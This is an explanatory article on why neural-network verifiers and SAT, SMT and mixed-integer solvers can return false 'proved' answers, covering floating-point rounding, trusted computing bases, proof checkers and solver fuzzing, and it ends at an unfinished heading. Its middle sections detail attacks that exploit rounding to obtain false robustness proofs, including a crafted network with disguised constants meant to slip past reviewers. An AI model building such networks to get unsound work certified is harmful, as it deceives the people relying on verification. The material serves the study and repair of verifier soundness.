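# Soundness failures in verifiers and the trusted computing base

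## What a verifier promises and what has to be trusted

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually by computer, that a system has a stated property. Testing tries some of the inputs a system might receive, whereas a proof covers all of them. A *verifier* is a program that takes a system and a property and returns "proved", "refuted" or "unknown". Verifiers for hardware and ordinary software have existed for decades, while those for neural networks are much newer. For both kinds, "proved" is the output of a program running on a machine, and it can be false.

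A standard example for neural networks is the claim "this network classifies every image within distance ε of this one alike". Researchers call this property *local robustness*. They care about it because image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial inputs: images that a person cannot tell from the original but that the network puts in a different class. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write the claim out roughly as follows. The network is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$, as a list of numbers, and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. If $x^*$ is the original image and $y$ its predicted class, the claim is

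$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x-x^*\|_p\le\varepsilon \text{ and every class } i:\quad f(x)_y-f(x)_i\ge 0.$$

The subscript $p$ specifies the distance measure. With $p=\infty$, a common choice for images, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel value.

A formula like this, together with the definitions it uses, is a *specification*. Szász and colleagues count a tie between two classes as robust and admit any list of real numbers as an image. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, require the original class to score strictly higher than every other class and admit only pixel values between 0 and 1. Two verifiers could therefore give different answers about the same network and image, and both could be correct under their own specifications.

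For the plain English claim to be true of a running system, all of the following have to hold:

1. The specification captures the property people care about. Rotating an image slightly can change many pixels a great deal, so a proof about small pixel changes may not cover it.
2. The mathematical model inside the verifier has the same weights, layers and operations as the network file.
3. The verifier's arithmetic does not turn a false bound into an apparently true one through rounding.
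4. The verifier's search covers every case, including the one that holds the counterexample.
5. If a second program confirms the answer, that program rejects bad evidence.
6. The compiler, libraries and operating system underneath carry out the source code faithfully.
7. The hardware computes what its manual describes.
8. The network in use matches the one the verifier examined, down to the number format and the order of operations.

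*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes the *trusted computing base* as a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without doing harm. For a verification result, the trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, including the statement and the assumptions as well as the programs and the machine.

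The trusted computing base is seldom small at present. α,β-CROWN came first in the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. According to its developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the tool runs on graphics processors through the general-purpose libraries PyTorch and CUDA, and it needs the commercial optimiser Gurobi on certain benchmarks. Anyone who relies on its "proved" answer also relies on all of that software, unless something else confirms the answer.

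### Exact search and safe bounds

Most verification methods assume a *ReLU network*. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant to get some number $z$, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs $\max(0,z)$. Once we know which neurons are positive and which are zero, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, which is easy to bound. But if $k$ neurons could be either positive or zero for images within distance ε, there are up to $2^k$ cases. The exact problem is NP-complete, as Szász and colleagues note, and every known method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

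A *complete* verifier looks for a counterexample and, in principle, either finds one or proves that none exists. Some complete verifiers use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution. Others use a mixed-integer solver, which minimises a linear quantity when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Here the quantity is the margin by which the original class outscores the others. If the smallest margin over all permitted images is positive, the network is robust.

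An *incomplete* verifier computes bounds that contain every possible output but may be too wide. For example, a toy network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 might compute $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$, which equals $|x|$. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Interval reasoning bounds each of the two neurons between 0 and 1, then adds the ranges to bound the output between 0 and 2. The property is true, but the verifier returns "unknown" because interval reasoning does not account for the fact that the two neurons cannot both equal 1 for the same input.

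Splitting the input at zero fixes the problem. On each half, one neuron is always zero, so the upper bound drops to 1 and the property follows. Branch-and-bound verifiers such as α,β-CROWN automate this process, alternating between quick bound computations and case splits.

The networks in VNN-COMP 2025 ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, but size alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. Vision transformers, a more complicated kind of image network, are hard to verify, so the α,β-CROWN team cut the models in one benchmark down to two and three layers.

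### Why a false "proved" is the worse error

A verifier is *sound* if every property it declares proved is true. It is *complete* if it declares every true property of the relevant kind proved. Either is trivial to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that always answers "proved" is complete. Szász and colleagues point to a less trivial example, a program that searches for adversarial images by trial and error and answers "proved" whenever it finds none. If the search runs the network as deployed, this program is complete, because it will find no adversarial images when none exist and will therefore answer "proved". It is also unsound, because it can miss adversarial images and answer "proved" when the property is false.

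A completeness bug wastes effort, but after an "unknown" the engineer still knows the question is open and can try another tool, retrain the network or monitor it while it runs. A *soundness bug*, a defect that lets a verifier or checker accept something false, removes the reason to do any of this, and the engineer may well drop the tests that would have exposed the fault. Lampson and colleagues ask for the same asymmetry in access control under the name "fail-secure": a broken untrusted component may cause the system to deny legitimate access, but never to grant improper access. In a proof assistant, a program that helps users write formal proofs and checks them, the damage spreads further, because once the program accepts one contradiction, it can be used to prove any statement.

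VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for an incorrect answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than fifteen times in sixteen. This deters guessing, but it is a much lower standard than proof.

The penalty also applies only when someone notices the error. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the true answer for a given instance is generally unknown. When tools disagree, the tool that claims a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it to check it. If no competitor finds a counterexample, a false "proved" can earn the same 10 points as a true one. This could easily happen on the vision transformer benchmark, because its proposers filtered out most images for which they could find an adversarial example. A program that always printed "proved" would score very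 well on it, and the proposers warn that the benchmark may fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

SobolBox, a 2025 entrant, samples the input space and labels the result "high-confidence but unsound" when it finds no violation. A user who reads that label can treat the result as test evidence, perhaps strong evidence. Without the label, the user could not distinguish the result from a proof by looking at the output alone.

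### Floating-point numbers

The definitions so far treat the network as a function on real numbers. Computers approximate real numbers with *floating-point numbers* of the form $s\cdot b^e$, where $s$ is the signed significand, $b$ the base (usually 2) and $e$ the exponent. Single precision uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the significand; double precision uses 1, 11 and 52. The significand also has a leading 1 that isn't stored, so single precision has 24 significant binary digits. After every operation, the processor rounds the result to a number it can represent.

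Consider $2^{24}=16{,}777{,}216$. From there upward, neighbouring single-precision numbers lie 2 apart, so 16,777,217 has no representation. It falls exactly halfway between two numbers that do, and the usual rule for ties returns the lower one here. The result is

$$(2^{24}+1)-2^{24}=0.$$

Szász and colleagues observe that the same calculation gives 1 in double precision. Changing the order also gives 1, even in single precision, because $(2^{24}-2^{24})+1$ avoids the intermediate value $2^{24}+1$, which single precision cannot represent. Unlike addition of real numbers, floating-point addition is not associative, so grouping the terms differently can change the result.

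A verifier that computes with ordinary floating-point numbers can get its bounds slightly wrong. The usual defence is *outward rounding*, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the interval contains the true value.

This does not settle what the network will output when it runs. A network's score comes from a very large number of additions, and their order depends on the software and the hardware. Jia and Rinard ran the same network with five implementations of convolution, the operation that slides a small filter across an image, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors. The outputs already differed after the first layer. On parallel hardware, the order of additions can even vary from one run to the next. So "this network" can refer to the one function that the formula defines on the real numbers, or to any of the many nearby functions that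 machines actually compute.

### Small checkers

Large solvers are too complicated for anyone to be certain they are correct by reading them. Sometimes their correctness can be made irrelevant. A *certificate* is data that a program outputs with its answer so that a simpler program, a *checker*, can confirm the answer. For "refuted", the certificate is the counterexample, and the checker runs the network on it once. A certificate for "proved" has to account for infinitely many inputs. In the toy example above, it would record the split at zero, and the checker would confirm that the two halves cover the whole range and recompute the bound on each, regardless of how the verifier found the split.

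Lampson and colleagues described the same division of labour for access control. Collecting evidence that a request is legitimate may require searching databases and contacting distant servers, but a very simple algorithm can then check whether the evidence is sufficient. If the system is organised well, only that algorithm and the encryption it relies on are in the trusted computing base.

For mathematical proofs, the idea of relying on a small checker goes back to N. G. de Bruijn, whose Automath was one of the first proof-checking systems. A formal proof may run to several megabytes, but the rules of logic are few, so the program that checks each step against them can be short enough to inspect. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, say that a proof assistant satisfies the *de Bruijn criterion* if a small program, which a skeptic could write themselves, can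 check its proofs independently.

To give a sceptic a certificate to check, a proof assistant must store the full low-level proof. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, contrasts this with a 1970s design that discards each step and uses the programming language's type system to ensure that only the logical rules can create a theorem. This saves memory, but a sceptic then has no certificate to check and must trust the assistant's *kernel*, the part that decides whether to accept a proof. But a kernel can be short. The one in the proof assistant HOL Light has fewer than 500 lines of code, according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*.

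*How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) separates the formal question of whether a file really contains a derivation in a given logic, which a machine can answer, from the informal question of whether the derived formula means what its author claims, which only a person can answer. That person need not read the proof, just the statement, the definitions behind it and any outstanding assumptions. This is much less to read, but the person must trust the software that displays it. The checker works on an internal representation of the formula while the reader looks at text, and if the two do not correspond, even a perfect check establishes nothing about what the reader saw.

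Paulson thinks the most important worry left after a full check is that the definitions and statements may be wrong, especially when they describe a real-world system. For example, no checker can determine whether the small pixel changes in the robustness claim are the changes that matter.

A checker depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor. Pollack thinks a bug in one of these is unlikely to make the checker accept a bad proof, and he finds it "incredible" that independent platforms would make the same mistake. A bug in the checker itself is a more serious concern, because it would be present on every machine that runs the program. He also concedes that verifying the whole stack cannot remove all doubt. That verification is another enormous proof that needs a checker, and its model of the hardware rests on physics, which depends on experiment.

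### Accident and attack

Pollack's estimate is about accidental failures. A compiler bug will rarely make a verifier accept a bad proof by chance, because the bug and the flaw in the proof are unrelated. But someone who knows about the bug can write a bad proof that exploits it.

Suppose a defect in a verifier affects one input in a trillion. A million random tests would have about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it, and the developers could fairly call the tool reliable. But an attacker who has worked out which input triggers the defect can hit it every time. A clean benchmark record is therefore evidence that the verifier is reliable on random inputs, but very little evidence that it is reliable against an attacker. An automated optimiser that keeps adjusting a network until a verifier answers "proved" could also end up exploiting the defect, even if nobody intended it to.

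Paulson discusses a contractor who cuts corners on a verified operating system and hides it, perhaps by tampering with how the proof assistant parses and displays formulas. Defending against that would mean building proof assistants with the full methods of security engineering, which he says "smacks of paranoia". He is surely right for mathematicians checking their own theorems, but his objection is weaker when the person who supplies the proof gains from its acceptance.

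Other researchers had already seen two well-known neural network verifiers, Reluplex and MIPVerify, occasionally give wrong answers on large benchmarks. Jia and Rinard set out to produce wrong answers systematically by exploiting rounding. They considered one attacker who can choose only the images that a fixed network receives, and another who also supplies the network, including its weights and architecture. The second attacker is realistic whenever an organisation uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from someone it does not trust.

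## Rounding errors inside neural network verifiers

Arithmetic with three significant digits is enough to produce a false proof. Suppose the specification requires a margin of at least 0, and for some permitted image the margin is

$$101-0.4-0.4-101=-0.8.$$

The property is false, but a verifier that works from left to right and rounds each result to the nearest three-digit number would report it as proved. The first subtraction gives 100.6, which rounds to 101. The second also gives 100.6 and rounds to 101. The verifier then computes the lower bound as 101 − 101 = 0, so it returns "proved".

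If the verifier rounds down instead, 100.6 becomes 100. The next result, 99.6, already fits in three digits, and the last is −1.4. This is a valid lower bound, though lower than necessary, and the verifier returns "unknown". Rounding up at every step gives 0, so outward rounding produces the interval from −1.4 to 0, which contains −0.8. The faulty calculation used the upper end of this interval as its lower bound.

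Single precision keeps about seven decimal digits rather than three, so each error is far smaller. But running a network can take millions of operations, and the errors from one layer feed into the next.

### Safe bounds, layer by layer

The simplest way to bound a network is interval propagation. A neuron computes $z=b+\sum_j w_jx_j$, and the verifier already knows that each input $x_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$. The smallest possible $z$ uses the lower ends for positive weights and the upper ends for negative ones:

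$$\underline{z}=b+\sum_{w_j\ge 0}w_jl_j+\sum_{w_j<0}w_ju_j.$$

Swapping the ends gives the largest possible $z$. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Tsao and Talbot, describes a version that rounds outward in every operation. ReLU needs no adjustment because it returns either its input or 0.

Linear bound propagation is usually tighter. For every neuron it stores two linear functions, one that never exceeds the neuron's value and one that never falls below it. If the input $z$ of a ReLU can range from $l<0$ to $u>0$, the upper function is the straight line through the two end points:

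$$\max(0,z)\le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

For $l=-2$ and $u=1$ the line is $z/3+2/3$, and neither coefficient has a finite decimal form. Rounding both up is unsafe because a larger slope lowers the line wherever $z$ is negative. For example, $0.334z+0.667$ equals −0.001 at $z=-2$, where ReLU outputs 0. The verifier has to raise the constant further, here to 0.668, to cover the slope's error over the whole range of $z$. Each such allowance loosens the bounds a little, and later layers can magnify this looseness.

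How much outward rounding slows a verifier depends on the software. Many verifiers run on graphics processors through PyTorch, which does not let a program control the rounding direction. PyRAT is one of the few verifiers that round outward on ordinary processors, but Tsao and Talbot point out that its PyTorch version lacks the same guarantee.

Using exact fractions would remove rounding from the verifier but make it much slower. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes a preliminary calculation for one small image network that takes tens of hours in exact fractions. The calculation took 19.5 seconds in double precision with the rounding error tracked, and gave almost identical bounds.

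### False proofs for a fixed network

Jia and Rinard first consider an attacker who can choose the images but cannot change the network. They trained two small networks, each with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. One classified handwritten digits from MNIST, and the other classified small colour photographs from CIFAR10.

They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses Gurobi to search for the smallest margin. Gurobi calculates in double precision, whereas the images and the attacked networks used single precision.

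A successful attack needed an image around which MIPVerify certified the network as robust, and a second image within ε of the first that the network, run in PyTorch, put in a different class. Jia and Rinard checked the distance in both single and double precision, so rounding in the pixel values could not explain the result.

The attack exploits irregular rounding errors. Changing a single pixel by at most a millionth made the scores jump erratically. No ReLU had switched between zero and positive, so in real arithmetic the scores would have moved along a straight line. An attacker can therefore keep nudging pixels until the rounding errors add up in the attacker's favor. This works only if the true margin is about as small as the errors, so the attacker needs an image around which the network is only just robust.

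Such images always exist for a continuous network that is robust around at least one image of a class and doesn't put every image in that class. Let $m(x')$ be the margin of the class at image $x'$, and let

$$f(x)=\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} m(x'),$$

where $x'$ ranges over permitted images. At the robust image $f$ is positive. At any image that the network puts in another class, $f$ is negative. Because $f$ is continuous, it takes every value in between on the way from one image to the other. For any $E>0$, however small, there is an image with $0<f(x)<E$.

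To find one, Jia and Rinard dimmed a test image by multiplying every pixel by a number α between 0 and 1. They ran a binary search on α, calling MIPVerify at each step, and aimed for two values less than $10^{-7}$ apart, with a proof of robustness at only one of them. The solver often became extremely slow as the two values got close. When it exceeded a time limit, they divided the remaining gap into 16 intervals and tried those instead.

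Next they used MIPVerify to find the image near the dimmed one that the network was closest to misclassifying. They had it check whether the margin always exceeds some tolerance τ. With another binary search, they found two values of τ, again less than $10^{-7}$ apart, where MIPVerify proved the claim for the smaller and refuted it for the larger. The refutation came with a counterexample, an image that the network should still classify correctly, but only barely.

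The last step was random hill climbing from that image, using the PyTorch implementation under attack. Each trial added noise of at most $2\times10^{-7}$ to a small patch and moved any pixel outside the permitted range back into it. The search kept the change if the computed margin fell. It made up to 1,000 passes over the image.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each dataset, against each of the five implementations of convolution:

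| Implementation | MNIST successes (of 32) | CIFAR10 successes (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of these successes. The attack worked in all 35 cases where the margin before hill climbing was below $8.3\times10^{-7}$, and in 18 of those PyTorch had already misclassified the image by that point. Most failures arose in the second step, where the solver timed out or its arithmetic differed too much from PyTorch's. A faster solver might well have raised the success rate.

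These numbers are evidence about what an attacker can do, not an error rate for ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard chose every brightness level to sit at the edge of the verified region.

Outward rounding inside MIPVerify would not, by itself, have stopped the attack. A margin of $10^{-7}$ is still positive, so the verdict "robust" can be true of the function on the real numbers while PyTorch, which computes a slightly different function, misclassifies the image. *Theoretical soundness* requires correct bounds on the network as a function over the real numbers, while *practical soundness* requires correct bounds on every output the network can give in its *deployment environment*, meaning the hardware, software, number format and order of operations with which it runs. Even an exact solver provides only theoretical soundness unless the network also runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and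 Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offers this.

### A network that makes CROWN give a false proof

CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on linear bounds, resisted the first attack. It proved robustness around 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but around none of the dimmed ones, whereas MIPVerify reported that the network was robust around all of them. CROWN's bounds are too loose to prove anything about such a thin margin.

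An attacker who supplies the network can get around this. Jia and Rinard built a small network with two classes. The score of the second class is always $10^{-7}$. The score of the first is the output of a ReLU neuron $u$, whose bias they set so that its maximum input over the permitted region is exactly 0. In real arithmetic, $u$ is therefore 0 for every permitted image, and CROWN proves that the second class always has the higher score.

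When a ReLU is always active, verifiers typically save time by merging its layer with the next into one linear layer with newly computed weights. PyTorch runs the layers one after another, so its rounding errors are different. Near the corner of the permitted region where the input of $u$ is highest, those errors can push $u$ above $10^{-7}$, and the network then predicts the first class. Hill climbing from that corner, this time with 10,000 passes, found such an image for all five implementations.

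Scores of $10^{-7}$ might make a reviewer suspicious, so the attacker can multiply both scores by $10^7$ and clip them to the range from −2 to 2. The margin in real arithmetic is then 1, and the rounding errors are as large as ordinary scores. The attacker can also hide the unusual constant by using several layers that each multiply by 10. Other researchers have built networks with backdoors that exploit the same kind of mismatch.

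### Can slack absorb the errors?

Jia and Rinard reject the idea of compensating for rounding errors by leaving some slack, such as verifying the network for ε = 0.1 and promising only 0.09999, or requiring a margin somewhat above 0. None of the complete floating-point verifiers they knew of guaranteed a bound on its error, so nobody could say how much slack was enough. An attacker who can rescale the scores can also exceed any fixed threshold, as the margin of 1 shows.

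Murray also tested the idea on a type of verifier that is harder to attack because it has slack built in. A margin has *Lipschitz constant* $L$ if moving the input by a distance $d$ never changes the margin by more than $Ld$. The network is then robust around $x$ if the margin at $x$ exceeds $L\varepsilon$. A single $L$ must cover the whole input space, so it usually overestimates how sensitive the network is near any particular image. The verifier Murray attacked, by Tobler and colleagues, had a formal correctness proof and calculated in exact fractions, so any false proof had to come from rounding in the network.

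Murray tried three networks, which classified MNIST digits, Fashion MNIST clothing images, and CIFAR-10 photographs. False proofs existed for all three, but only at tiny radii, between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$ in single precision. At the standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 (in Euclidean distance), a search around the test images that had passed found no counterexample among images with normal 8-bit pixel values.

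Murray then altered the weights. In the MNIST network, Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and added constants to the output layer to remove the effect. In real arithmetic the two changes cancel, apart from a small effect on which ReLUs are active, and $L$ stays exactly the same. In single precision, numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the large values cause large rounding errors, which remain after the output layer subtracts the million.

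The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The verifier declared it robust around 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and Murray's search refuted 24 of those proofs. After similar changes to the Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the search refuted 204 and 370 proofs, or 2.5% and 7.9% of each network's proofs. The search can miss counterexamples, so more of the proofs may be wrong.

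Jia and Rinard were therefore right that slack is no guarantee, and it is also a weak defence when an attacker supplies the weights. For an honestly trained network in single precision, slack seems to work well in practice because the rounding errors happen to be tiny, but the verifier never checks their size.

Some methods output a *certified radius*, the distance within which the prediction cannot change, and rounding can inflate it too. A Lipschitz-based method divides the margin by $L$. If the computed quotient is slightly too large, adversarial images can lie between the true radius and the reported one. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein found such images in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2024), according to Murray. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, derives its radius from a theorem that assumes ideal noise on real-valued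 pixels. Voráček and Hein showed that floating-point noise violates this assumption and can make the reported radius false.

### Bounding the network's own rounding errors

Murray's repair adds an explicit allowance for the errors of the running network. Let $m$ be the margin in real arithmetic and $\hat m$ the margin that the network actually computes. Suppose the two differ by at most $E_0$ at the image $x$ and by at most $E_\varepsilon$ at every image within ε of it. Then for each such image $x'$,

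$$\hat m(x')\ \ge\ m(x')-E_\varepsilon\ \ge\ m(x)-L\varepsilon-E_\varepsilon\ \ge\ \hat m(x)-E_0-L\varepsilon-E_\varepsilon.$$

If the last expression is positive for every competing class, the running network cannot change its answer. The argument has to go through $m$ because $L$ applies only to the function on the real numbers. Rounding can make the computed scores for two inputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are.

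The allowances come from a layer-by-layer calculation,

$$D_\ell=\alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1}+\beta_\ell,\qquad D_0=0,$$

where $D_\ell$ bounds the error after layer $\ell$, $\alpha_\ell$ is the most by which the layer can magnify an incoming error, and $\beta_\ell$ is the error it adds. For a sum of $n$ products in single precision, the error is at most $(1+2^{-24})^n-1$ times the sum of the products' absolute values, plus a minute term for numbers close to zero. This holds for any order of additions. The method also has to rule out overflow, since the error formula fails once a number becomes too large for the format.

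The new check rejected every false proof that Murray had found. Murray proved the underlying theorems in the proof assistant Rocq, but a separate, unverified Python program applies them, so that program belongs to the trusted computing base.

The drop in verified robustness from allowing for rounding error depends heavily on the method. Murray compared the new verifier with GPUPoly, part of the ERAN toolkit, which propagates linear bounds with outward rounding on graphics processors. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust, first in real arithmetic and then with an allowance for single precision. The EMNIST networks classify handwritten characters.

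| Network | Murray, real | Murray, single | GPUPoly, real | GPUPoly, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

GPUPoly adds a rounding allowance to every product in its analysis, and these allowances compound through the layers, while Murray's method adds its allowance once, to the final margin. Its figures also rely on measurements from a double-precision run of the network, and without them the CIFAR-10 result drops to 16.96%.

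The comparison favours Murray in that all five networks were trained with a method designed for Lipschitz-based verification. It favours GPUPoly in other ways, because GPUPoly had to cover a smaller set of images and ran in a modified version that undercounts the rounding. GPUPoly's own single-precision mode proved almost nothing on four of the five networks.

In double precision, the allowance for rounding error did not reduce the number of images either tool could prove robust. In half precision, which has 11 significant binary digits, neither tool could prove any image robust. Neither tool therefore helps people who deploy networks in low-precision formats to save time or memory.

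Mixed-integer verifiers can make a similar allowance. FMIPVerify, the tool Yang, Chen and colleagues present in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (2024), does so by representing floating-point results as intervals of real numbers. An encoding of this kind requires a neuron's value to lie within a stated error of its weighted sum, rather than to equal it. Murray notes that the published tests used 7 × 7 pixel images and networks about a tenth the size of those in the table.

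Another approach translates the network into a C program, which fixes the order of operations, and then runs a general program verifier that models floating-point arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested several such verifiers on 912 tasks. In its basic configuration, ESBMC solved 162 tasks with no wrong answers and ran out of time or memory on the rest. Modeling the arithmetic precisely is not much use, however, if the verifier has other soundness bugs. PeSCo declared 10 false properties true, and 27 when given the code of a standard mathematics library. Most of CBMC's errors were harmless false alarms, with 121 in its basic configuration.

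Jia and Rinard also describe a fix that changes the network itself. If every activation is a multiple of $s_0$ and every weight a multiple of $s_1$, then every exact sum of their products is a multiple of $s_0s_1$. As long as the implementation's error is less than half of this step, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. With $s_0=s_1=1/16$, for instance, the step is 1/256, and rounding removes any error below 1/512. The verifier and the network then compute the same function on any machine whose error stays below the limit. When they wrote, however, researchers knew much less about training and verifying such networks than about ordinary ones.

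### Which verifiers round outward

α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2025, does not. Murray lists it with Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA, NeVer2 and NNV as tools that assume real arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations. PyRAT rounds outward in its own calculations on ordinary processors. DeepZ and DeepPoly, the methods in ERAN, also make allowances for rounding in the network, as does FMIPVerify.

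Outward rounding usually follows one order of operations, but the running network may use another. In double precision, $(1+1)+2^{53}$ is exact, so outward rounding returns the single value $2^{53}+2$, but a machine that computes $(2^{53}+1)+1$ gets $2^{53}$. In February 2026 slides that use this example, Continental (2026) announced two upcoming verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, which their developers say will handle such differences.

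Tsao and Talbot's new solver, JET, combines outward-rounded intervals with case splitting on graphics processors. It repeatedly divides the space of possible values into smaller boxes, discards those that cannot contain a counterexample, and leaves a box undecided once it is narrower than $10^{-6}$. They report that in preliminary experiments on a VNN-COMP 2025 benchmark, JET's answers were numerically sound, while several leading verifiers gave unsound ones.

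They also identify a weak point in older tools that already round outward. Bound propagation alone is incomplete, so these tools typically pass the cases they cannot settle to a mixed-integer solver. That solver uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic with its own tolerances, which can break the soundness guarantee.

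## Wrong answers from SAT, SMT and mixed-integer solvers

To check robustness with a general-purpose solver, a complete verifier encodes three sets of conditions: the image lies in the permitted region, every neuron's value follows from the layer before it, and some other class scores at least as high as the original one. The solver then checks whether all of these can hold at once. A solution is a counterexample. If the solver reports that no solution exists, the verifier reports the property as proved.

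*SAT solvers* take a formula whose variables are either true or false. They return "satisfiable", along with an assignment that makes the formula true, or "unsatisfiable". *SMT solvers* (for "satisfiability modulo theories") also accept numbers, strings, arrays and other data types, each with its own set of rules, called a theory. The best known are Z3 and cvc5, the successor to CVC4. *Mixed-integer solvers* take linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, and return either a solution or "infeasible".

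Anyone can check a "satisfiable" answer by substituting the solver's values into the formula. An "unsatisfiable" answer, which a verifier needs in order to report "proved", is harder to check because it is a claim about every possible assignment, and a formula with just 100 true-or-false variables has about $10^{30}$ of them. CRIL's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026) gives the results of a competition for solvers of linear constraints on 0/1 variables. It explains that a program checks every solution a solver returns. For "unsatisfiable" answers, the organisers check only that no other solver found a solution, and they warn that such an answer "is not reliable".

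### Where SMT solvers go wrong

Before an SMT solver starts searching, it simplifies the formula with many rewriting rules, and one incorrect rule can lose a solution. Suppose a solver replaced $xy=x$ with $y=1$, which is correct unless $x=0$. The formula "$xy=x$ and $y=2$" has the solution $x=0$, $y=2$, but after the replacement it requires $y$ to equal both 1 and 2, so the solver would report "unsatisfiable".

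*On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) traces one wrong answer from Z3 to the rewriting of the operator for stating that several values are all different. Other wrong answers came from CVC4, which replaced square roots invalidly, reused a variable during a simplification, and had an incorrect rule for the size of sets. The developers fixed one Z3 string bug by adding a missing axiom in two lines of code.

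Solvers can also give wrong answers on formulas that combine theories. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (Maltsis and Winterer, 2026) describes a formula that mixes integers with a cosine. Once the cosines of zero are evaluated, the formula requires integers $a$ and $b$ with $12=b\cdot(a/0.57936)$. Their product would have to be 6.95232, which is impossible for integers, but Z3 reported "satisfiable" and returned values that did not satisfy the formula.

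A part of a formula that looks irrelevant can trigger a bug. In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) found a cvc5 bug that disappears when a statement beginning "there exists an integer $f$" is removed, even though nothing after that phrase mentions $f$. The statement made the solver take a different path through its code. Such bugs are hard to find by testing each feature separately.

### Testing a solver with formulas whose answer is known

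*Fuzzing* means running a program on a huge number of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. A tester can easily notice a crash, but has to know the right answer to notice a wrong one.

One way to find wrong answers is to give the same formula to two solvers. If one returns "satisfiable" and the other returns "unsatisfiable", the tester substitutes the first solver's solution into the formula. If the formula is then true, the second solver is wrong. This method misses any mistake that both solvers make. It also needs two solvers that support the same features, so for features specific to one solver, Sun and colleagues compared different versions of that solver.

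Semantic fusion needs only one solver. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, start from two formulas that they know to be satisfiable and that share no variables, such as

$$\varphi_1:\ x>0\ \text{and}\ x>1,\qquad \varphi_2:\ y<0\ \text{and}\ y<1.$$

They introduce a new variable $z=x+y$. Then $x=z-y$ and $y=z-x$, so they can replace some occurrences of $x$ and $y$ with these expressions. Replacing the second $x$ and the first $y$ gives

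$$x>0\ \text{and}\ z-y>1\ \text{and}\ z-x<0\ \text{and}\ y<1.$$

This formula must also be satisfiable, so a solver that reports "unsatisfiable" is wrong. For any solution of each original, say $x=2$ and $y=-1$, we can set $z=x+y=1$. Then $z-y$ is 2 and $z-x$ is −1, the same values as the $x$ and $y$ they replaced, so every condition still holds.

The originals are trivial to solve, but the fused formula mixes their variables and can reach code that neither original reaches. Fusion by multiplication, $z=xy$, turns linear formulas into non-linear ones. CVC4 reported that one such formula had no solution, although $x=y=-1$, $z=1$ satisfies it. A recent code change had introduced the bug.

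Fusing two unsatisfiable formulas takes more care. "$x>0$ and $x<0$" has no solution, and neither does "$y\neq y$". If we substitute in the same way, we can get "$x>0$ and $z-y<0$ and $z-x\neq y$", which has the solution $x=1$, $y=1$, $z=0$. Nothing forces $z$ to equal $x+y$, so Winterer and colleagues add the equation $z=x+y$ to the formula. They also join the two originals with "or" rather than "and", which tends to make the solver do more work.

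The two kinds of fusion find different errors. A wrong "unsatisfiable" would make a verifier return a false "proved", while a wrong "satisfiable" would produce a false alarm, which the verifier can catch by testing the counterexample. Fuzzing researchers usually call both "soundness bugs", so their totals include errors that could not by themselves produce a false proof. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020) presents STORM, a fuzzer that looks only for wrong "unsatisfiable" answers by generating formulas that are satisfiable by construction. It found 29 bugs that produced such answers.

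### What the fuzzing campaigns found

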